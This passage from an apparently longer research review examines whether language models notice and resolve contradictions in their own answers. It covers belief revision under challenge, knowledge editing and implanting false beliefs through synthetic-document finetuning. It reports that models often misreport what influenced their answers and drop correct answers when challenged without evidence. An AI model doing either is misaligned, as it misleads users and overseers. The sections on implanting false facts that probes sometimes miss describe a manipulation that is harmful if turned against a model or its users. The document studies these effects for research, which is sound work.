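| Revises an answer | Says that Belfast is in Waldo County after all | It drops the same answer in every repeat |
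| Reinterprets a term | Says that it took the second question to be about Belfast in Northern Ireland | It says yes to a fresh question about Belfast, Maine |
| Gives way | Withdraws an answer because the prompt seems to object | It also withdraws answers that are compatible |

A model rejects the contradiction if it revises an answer or says that one of the answers must be wrong, even if it can't tell which. If it instead reinterprets a term, and its answer to a fresh question supports that reading, the original answers did not contradict each other.

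The model's own explanation is not enough, because models are poor at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion changed their answer, nine models reported its influence only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini reported it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

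### Contradictions that people fail to notice

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, the psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo ran a similar test on people. They gave each of 500 US adults one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. When the questions came in this order, or the equivalent order for another set, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers. In the reverse order, 8% did. The researchers counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question as consistent, so that fewer guesses would be mistaken for beliefs.

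Each person then saw all three questions again with their answers, and could change some of them. People whose answers were inconsistent had about seven times the odds of changing an answer. Of the 83 people who changed something, 70% changed an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency.

Sommer and Lombrozo propose that people can't check all their beliefs against each other, so they check only the ones they have in mind at the same time. Someone who has just thought about mammals having hair is likely to use that knowledge when asked whether whales have hair, but someone asked about whales first may picture smooth skin and say no. On this view, people can hold contradictory beliefs about a dull subject without any wishful thinking, because they have never thought about the relevant facts together.

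People in the experiment could remember what they had said a minute earlier, whereas a language model answering in separate conversations has none of its earlier answers in its context. It may have stored the fact that Belfast is in Waldo County and still fail to retrieve it when a question is worded in a particular way. Showing the model its answers together removes this obstacle, so if it still accepts both, it does so for another reason.

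The second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether inconsistent answers came from misunderstood questions. It added deliberately ambiguous sets, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" The first question seems to be about species of duck until the second mentions males. Among people who answered an ambiguous set inconsistently, 87% blamed their interpretation of the questions and 8% blamed their answers. For sets like the one about whales, 56% blamed their interpretation and 42% blamed their answers.

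Participants attributed more than half of the apparent contradictions in the ordinary sets to how they had interpreted the questions, though some may have said this to avoid admitting a mistake. Sommer and Lombrozo are confident that 8% of the participants held inconsistent beliefs, and call this a highly conservative estimate. Most tests of language models count every clash as a contradiction, and none of those described earlier includes asking the model how it understood the question.

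### Controls for the reflection test

Compatible pairs show how often the model rejects answers that fit together. Suppose a model outputs "these cannot both be true" for 80% of contradictory pairs and 30% of compatible ones. If it rejects 30% of pairs regardless of content, the corrected rate for contradictory pairs is (0.80 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.71.

Models sometimes call consistent statements contradictory. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested them on sentences that refer to their own truth, using two versions of each problem with the same consistent solution. Models called the problem inconsistent 23.4 percentage points more often when the truth of the sentences could not be settled step by step. Ordinary claims are easier for models to judge. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) reports that ChatGPT could reliably rate the consistency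 of two claims from 0 to 10, based on 100 ratings of each pair, but the claims were not the model's own answers.

Swapping the order of the two answers shows whether a model chooses which one to withdraw by its position. A model that always withdraws the second answer will seem to revise its beliefs in every trial, but it will withdraw a different answer when the order changes.

Models treat text differently when a prompt presents it as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output, although they correct the same error when it comes from a user. The rate of such failures was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

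Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured the effect of attribution in another way. They had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new conversation, each model answered the question and, if it was right, saw one of its arguments for a wrong option. On average, the models abandoned their correct answer 48.7% of the time when the argument was anonymous and 55.7% when the prompt said that the model had written it in an earlier session. The increase was 7 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.7 for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

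Both results suggest that models judge text more favourably when it is labelled as their own. A tester should therefore run the test twice, once with both answers labelled as the model's and once with both labelled as someone else's. If the model rejects the pair only when it is labelled as someone else's, it can recognise the contradiction but fails to apply that ability to its own answers.

**Challenges with no new information** show how often a model changes its answer just because it is asked again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind ...*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it advice from an invented adviser with a stated accuracy and let it choose again. This prompt either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".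 Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was displayed and 32.5% when it wasn't. When the prompt displayed the model's answer but hid the adviser's, it contained no new information, and the model never changed its answer.

A neutral prompt therefore need not make a model give way, but an objection often does. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses option a. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in b should fall to:

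(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

It should still choose b. By this standard, the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested gave opposing advice too much weight compared with agreeing advice. A prompt that presents one answer as an objection to the other would therefore exaggerate how often a model rejects contradictions. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, which similarly found that models often accepted a counterargument in conversation even though they could pick the correct response when shown both responses side by side.

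The best-known direct test of how a model judges its own conflicting answers was informal and lacked these controls. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) asked chatbots the same questions in different languages and pointed out when their answers conflicted. Some retracted an answer. Gemini sometimes kept both answers by drawing a distinction between the cases, though its justifications were mixed. Because the test had no compatible pairs for comparison, it can't show whether the retractions were real revisions or deference to the person pointing out the conflict.

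### Whether models defend confident answers more than doubtful ones

When two answers conflict, a reasonable model should usually give up the one it is less sure of. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it does not defer more often on answers it is confident in than on doubtful ones. Models that rarely defer and models that often defer can both meet this definition.

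In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured this property in seven models. They challenged each answer with a phrase that contained no evidence, such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." They then sorted the answers into ten groups by the model's initial confidence and calculated how often the model kept its answer in each group. The score is the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers. It is 1 if that rate always rises with confidence and −1 if it always falls. The table gives averages over four datasets, which cover computer code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

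| Model | Score | Correct answers kept (%) | Wrong answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61 | 27 |

The scores are positive, so a model's confidence somewhat predicts which answers it will keep. But GPT-4o mini, which had the highest score, kept its wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones, so a high score does not mean that a model keeps the right answers. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so a model could score 1 even if its rate of keeping answers rose only from 50% to 51% across the ten groups.

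The result can depend heavily on how the researchers measure confidence. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and 0.64 when they used the share of 100 sampled replies that agreed with its answer. A tester who predicts which of two conflicting answers a model will give up should therefore use more than one measure of confidence.

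A revised answer can be worse than the original. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

### Stated beliefs and bets

Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in line with the probabilities they state, using 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave its probability for an event, then saw the market's probability and had to place a bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% should bet against it when the market's probability is 70%, because the market overprices the event by the model's estimate.

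In every version of the test, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bets on a fair coin toss at unfair odds, so difficulty with betting itself does not explain these results.

However, the two prompts may have produced different beliefs. Only the betting prompt includes the market's probability, and it also instructs the model to form an estimate before betting. The model in the example might now estimate 75% and bet on the event, which would be consistent with its new estimate but not with its old one. The experiment shows that a model's answer in one context is a poor predictor of its choice in another. To test whether the model treats the two as contradictory, a tester would have to show it the first probability and the bet together.

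### A graded measure of stability

Dies and colleagues try to predict which answers a model will change when challenged, based on how each belief fits with the model's other beliefs. They adapt the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief is stable if it remains probable given any other statement the believer does not reject. Leitgeb's test treats a belief that fails for one such statement the same as one that fails for nearly all of them, so they instead measure the share of these statements that leave the belief's score on a truth probe above a threshold.

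Dies and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris.

Median stability was lower for word definitions (0.74) and the uses of medicines (0.71) than for city locations (0.88). The probability of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 after controlling for probability. This agreement suggests that the stability score measures more than noise, though the wording of the statements could also produce it.

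To compare beliefs of similar probability but different stability, Dies and colleagues challenged each answer three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" They measured movement, which is the average change in the probability of the original answer from one reply to the next, ignoring direction. If that probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.8, then to 0.6, the movement is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.17.

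The less stable belief moved more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, but the difference was usually small, and in one combination the more stable belief clearly moved more. The measure of movement includes increases in support for the original answer, so a high value doesn't mean that the model withdrew that answer.

The challenges do not mention any other belief, so they test resistance to doubt rather than the response to a contradiction. Stability might still help a tester choose which answers to put through the reflection test. Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a training goal, because a false belief that survived all contrary evidence would be perfectly stable.

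### Longer contexts and extended reasoning

A model's answer can also change because the conversation has grown longer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three errors a model can make in this situation. It can lose a belief it should have kept, keep one it should have updated, or react to irrelevant text. Counting only changed answers does not distinguish these errors.

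Repeating a question can shift a model's answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one context. Their answer probabilities drifted at first and later settled, although the repeated answers added no new information. This is another reason to repeat the reflection test in fresh conversations.

When a model reasons in writing, it adds to its own context, and people who read that reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer assume that its beliefs change in step with the text. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* tests this assumption by comparing a model's beliefs before and after the context grows. Training on code and mathematics improved the consistency between beliefs and text but increased logical failures, so the paper concludes that consistent beliefs do not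 always accompany answers that look consistent on the surface.

Extended reasoning could help a model notice a contradiction by bringing related facts into its context, much as the reversed question order did for people. Research on self-correction offers some evidence for this. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that fourteen open models failed, at an average rate of 64.5%, to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could evidently recognise most of the errors but often did not check for them without the prompt. These figures cover only errors, so they don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

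In Pal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, kept 61% of its correct answers when challenged and only 27% of its wrong ones. The second figure is low partly because the model made only about 19 mistakes on the 1,000 school mathematics problems and gave up all of them. Without that dataset, it kept 55% of its correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones, a gap about the same as the 19 points for GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning.

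Other evidence is more limited or less favourable. Kumaran and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-preview also tended to stick with answers it could see, but they tested it on only 150 questions per condition. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off reasoning in all their models, so their results may overstate how easily the same models yield when they can reason first. In the earlier experiments with false claims from supposed peers, step-by-step reasoning sometimes made models more likely to abandon a correct answer.

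A tester could measure the effect of reasoning by running the reflection test with reasoning on and off. If reasoning makes the model reject more contradictory pairs without making it reject more compatible ones, it is helping the model recognize contradictions. If rejections rise equally for both, reasoning has only made the model more likely to reject any pair.

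## Changing one belief and checking the related answers

To test whether a model's answers depend on one another, a researcher can change one of its beliefs and check which other answers change. A model that rejects a contradiction on reflection has both answers in its prompt, so the reflection test doesn't show whether one answer depends on the other when the questions are asked separately. Correlations between separate answers don't show this either, because the model may have memorised each answer on its own.

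The comparison is imperfect because no method can yet change exactly one belief in a model. Most methods alter the model's parameters, which also changes many unrelated answers. A changed answer is therefore evidence of dependence on the edited belief only if the new fact implies that answer and similar edits to unrelated facts do not produce it.

### Moving the Louvre to Rome

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of false facts, one of which is that the Louvre is in Rome rather than Paris. Suppose an edit makes a model believe this. The table sorts some related questions by what should happen to their answers.

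| Question | Before | After | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy | Change |
| What is the main language spoken around the Louvre? | French | Italian | Change |
| Is the Louvre nearer to Notre-Dame or the Colosseum? | Notre-Dame | The Colosseum | Change |
| Who painted the *Mona Lisa*? | Leonardo da Vinci | Leonardo da Vinci | No change |
| Which city is the Colosseum in? | Rome | Rome | No change |
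| Which currency do visitors to the Louvre use? | Euro | Euro | No change |
| Which city is the *Mona Lisa* in? | Paris | Rome, unless the painting stayed behind | Open |
| Did French kings live in the Louvre? | Yes | Yes, if the building moved later; probably not, if it was always in Rome | Open |

The currency question doesn't test whether the edit spreads, because France and Italy both use the euro and a model unaffected by the edit would also get it right. The question would be useful if the edit moved the Louvre to London, where the currency is the pound.

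An edit can also create a mere association between "Louvre" and "Rome" that affects other answers, much as answers to Chen and colleagues' software questions shifted towards "Oracle Corporation". A tester can check for this by asking where I. M. Pei, the architect of the Louvre's glass pyramid, was born. If the model now says Rome instead of Guangzhou, its answer of "Italy" to the country question may come from the same association.

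The open questions have no single right answer, but a tester can still check whether the model's answers to them are consistent. The model could answer that engineers moved the building in 2020 or that a pope built it in Rome, but giving both answers would be inconsistent.

### Early measurements of spread

In 2021, researchers were testing edits on models with about 100 million parameters. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) added two measures to the usual check that an edit had worked. They test whether the model also accepts statements that the new belief entails, and whether its answers on similar but logically independent statements stay the same. For example, if an edit teaches a model that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also accept that a viper has a brain, but its answer on whether a viper is venomous should not change. The paper later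 appeared under a new title, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023).

After the researchers corrected a false belief, the model's accuracy on the entailed statements rose from 58.3% to 75.5%. This gain is about 41% of the possible improvement, (75.5 − 58.3)/(100 − 58.3).

Editing one belief often changed unrelated answers. In a test on facts about people, if an edit changed which award the chemist Mary Good had received, the model's answer about where she was educated should have stayed the same. Only 47.9% of such answers did, compared with 63.5% of answers to other questions in the dataset. After ten edits in a row, the share fell to 7.4%. Some of these changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, because on a separate set of questions the models kept about 96% of their correct answers but only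 75% of their wrong ones.

Hase and colleagues also drew a "belief graph" by changing the model's answer to each of 10,444 statements in turn and adding an arrow from that statement to every other statement whose answer changed. They could see no reason why particular statements were connected. If changing A changed B and changing B changed C, then changing A also changed C about 67% of the time. This could reflect chains of inference or unstable answers. For 5% of the statements, more than a thousand different edits changed the answer, and statements that change this easily would complete many such chains without any inference.

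### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit requires. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular entities, all from Wikidata. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the range of average accuracy for three editing methods applied to GPT-2.

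| Test | Example question | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 27–39 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 17–38 |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 14–39 |
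| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 34–39 |

Two further tests check whether the edit also applies to the name Prince Roger Nelson, and whether the model still names Prince's real sibling Tyka Nelson. Accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8% in every setting. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose relevant facts the model already knew before the edit, so the low scores don't reflect ignorance of those facts.

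The methods that changed parameters scored 38% to 66% on average across models and types of fact. Putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that ..." worked better, by an average of 29 points for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. That model could evidently combine the new fact with others when the fact was in its prompt. This is some evidence that missing background knowledge did not cause the failures, though a model may combine facts more easily when one of them is in its context.

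In a sample of failures after parameter edits, GPT-2 gave its old answer to the related question only 27% of the time and LLaMA 20.5%. Otherwise they gave a different wrong answer or text such as "unknown". Most failures would have kept the old answer if the related answers were wholly disconnected from the edited fact, so the edits did affect those answers, but mostly damaged them. This need not mean that the models inferred one answer from the other, since the same methods also damaged facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

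Edits to facts about famous entities carried over less well to related facts. With one method, GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular entity affects more related facts. Another possibility is that the training text states many of those related facts directly, so the model has stored them separately.

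Later papers disagree about which test is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) says it is logical generalisation, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says it is questions that combine two facts, and reports that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. In GPT-2, the hardest test depended on the editing method, which suggests that the scores reflect both the method and how the model organises its knowledge.

### Why rational revision has no simple standard

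Both benchmarks depend on someone listing in advance what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often impossible. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, that doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian or both from a third country. Similarly, if it learns that the moon is made of cheese, that leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese back and reported it as rock.

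Two people with different background beliefs can also rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact, so a tester needs to know a model's other beliefs before judging how it revised them. Edits usually come without a source, and a sensible person told only that "the Space Needle is in London" might doubt the speaker instead of changing their belief about where it is. Many consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely it seems to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

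To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right revision. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model calculates the probability of an occupation by averaging over possible schools:

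P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person), summed over all schools

Suppose that 80% of people from an architecture school become architects, compared with 5% from a drama school. If there is a 90% chance that Arthur attended the architecture school and a 10% chance that he attended the drama school, the probability that he is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. If new evidence raises the chance that he attended the drama school to 95%, the probability that he is an architect falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09.

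The language model learned the edited facts almost perfectly. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as one about a person's occupation, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones on these questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

However, the 1% depends on a debatable formula, which predicts a person's occupation only from their school and ignores how often the training text stated that person's occupation. If a hundred sentences say that Arthur is an architect, learning that he went to drama school is a poor reason to think he isn't one. A Bayesian model that counted those sentences would often keep the old answer, as the language model did. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other reference models are possible. They also note that their small model seemed not to have learned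 what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so its probabilities were incoherent before any edit.

### Training on synthetic documents

The methods in RippleEdits change a fact through a single sentence. Synthetic document finetuning instead trains a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that presuppose a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method in Llama 3.3 70B with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which alters selected parameters to link a subject to a new object.

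For each of 24 false claims, the researchers wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For synthetic-document training, another language model wrote 40,000 documents based on each account. The researchers added the same number of ordinary web pages so that the trained model would be less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

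The indirect questions never mentioned the claim. Some were about a consequence of it, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and some required a rough estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Others were tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. Prompting and synthetic documents usually led to answers that fitted the false claim, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the model. They either told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

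A truth probe trained on ordinary facts gave similar results whether a claim was implanted by prompting or through synthetic documents. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. A prompted model can therefore pass the probe test and still abandon the claim when challenged.

The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, using a smaller Llama model that had learned 20 false claims and 20 true ones. The table shows the results for beliefs implanted with synthetic documents, by category of plausibility.

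| Category | Example of a false claim | Behaviour | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually acts on the claim and defends it | Missed every claim |
| Event covered by the training data | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually acts on the claim and defends it | Missed three of five |
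| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually acts on the claim and defends it | Detected the claims |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Acts on it less reliably and often gives it up | Detected the claims |

Success with recent events is weak evidence, because the model often gave answers that fitted those claims even without the training. If the stricter probe detects a claim, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues suggest the probe may pick up quirks of the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

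A model can hold an implanted belief inconsistently. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. A tester who used only one of these tasks would have misjudged how firmly the model held the belief.

### Follow-up studies

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, adapted these tests for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They tried to create one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, and compared it with 25 models that had each learned one false fact from synthetic documents. The 25 models, which served as a partial replication, applied their false facts when answering indirect questions and maintained them better under challenge than the new model did.

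The researchers also translated the activations in the model's middle layers into vocabulary and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up. These words were prominent when a model trained on synthetic documents processed false facts it had not learned, but not when it processed the fact implanted in it. This agrees with the results of the standard truth probe in Slocum and colleagues' study.

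As a side effect, models trained on a single false fact became considerably worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the imaginary Ondari River. This narrow training may therefore have changed how readily they accept claims in general. If so, a model might accept a related false claim without inferring it from the one it was trained on.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to check for this problem. For example, it tested whether a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 became more confident that publishers would update astronomy textbooks. A 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the controls more stable but did not always revise the related beliefs, so a test without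 controls would make the smaller model's beliefs look better connected.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal and conservative conversations affected their answers less as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training text. Logical implication doesn't depend on such similarity. If the Louvre has moved to Rome, it is in Italy, however different the two sentences look. The fading effect therefore suggests that the changes in the models' answers come at least partly from association.

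It is also hard to decide what counts as successfully changing a belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of the earliest results with synthetic documents, considers measurement the core problem. It says that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a tester could check.

### Crude edits and disconnected knowledge

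When related answers stay the same after an edit, the model may have stored them separately, or the edit may have changed how the model completes one sentence without changing the fact it draws on elsewhere. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues add that a model trained to imitate many authors may hold different beliefs for different personas, and an edit may change the belief of only one persona.

Evidence suggests that how far an edit spreads to related answers depends on both the editing method and the model. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit and synthetic documents gave very different results in the same model, so AlphaEdit's failures can't all be due to disconnected knowledge in the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on invented families, the same kind of edit spread in models with a bilinear structure but hardly spread in the others, so the way a model organises facts can also limit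 spread.

The variety of the training text also has a large effect. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Greater variety greatly improved performance on indirect questions but made little difference on direct ones. A tester who used only paraphrases of one account might have concluded that the related beliefs were disconnected.

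But varied documents make the test results harder to interpret. The accounts they are based on include supporting details and likely consequences, so some documents may state answers to the test questions, and the model would then have learned those answers directly. To test whether the related answers depend on the changed belief, a researcher should remove every document that states or implies a tested consequence and check whether the answers still change.

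*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the parameter changes for learning one fact with those for learning a related fact, and measures how their similarity correlates with the spread of an edit from one fact to the other. This similarity could help predict which facts an edit will affect. However, two facts could need similar changes because their sentences share words, even if neither fact depends on the other.

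A graded measure of spread would also help. Using log-odds, a tester can calculate:

spread = (change in related answer − average change after control edits) / change in edited answer

Suppose an edit raises the log-odds of "the Louvre is in Rome" from −4 to 3 and the log-odds of "the Louvre is in Italy" from −4 to 0.5. Edits about other museums raise the log-odds of the Italy statement by 1 on average. The spread is (4.5 − 1)/7 = 0.5, so the related answer clearly moved. The revision is still incoherent, because the model assigns a probability of about 95% to the Louvre being in Rome but only 62% to its being in Italy.

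To check whether an old stored fact is blocking the change, a tester can use the same method to teach the model that an invented museum is in Rome. The model has no stored country for this museum, so it has to infer the country from the city. The tester should first confirm that the model knows Rome is in Italy.

| Country given for the invented museum | Country given for the Louvre | Likely explanation |
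|---|---|---|
| Italy | Italy | The country follows from the city, or from an association with it |
| Italy | France | The model can make the inference, but a separate record of the Louvre's country remains |
| No clear answer | France | The edit did not produce a usable fact, or the model cannot combine the two stored facts |

In the last case, the tester can let the model reason in writing or repeat the edit with more varied documents that never mention a country. If the model now gives Italy as the invented museum's country, the original edit or the lack of written reasoning was at fault. If the model still answers France for the Louvre, the tester can edit that answer directly too. If it then also places the Louvre in Italy when the question is asked in other forms, those forms probably share a record of the country that is separate from the record of the city.
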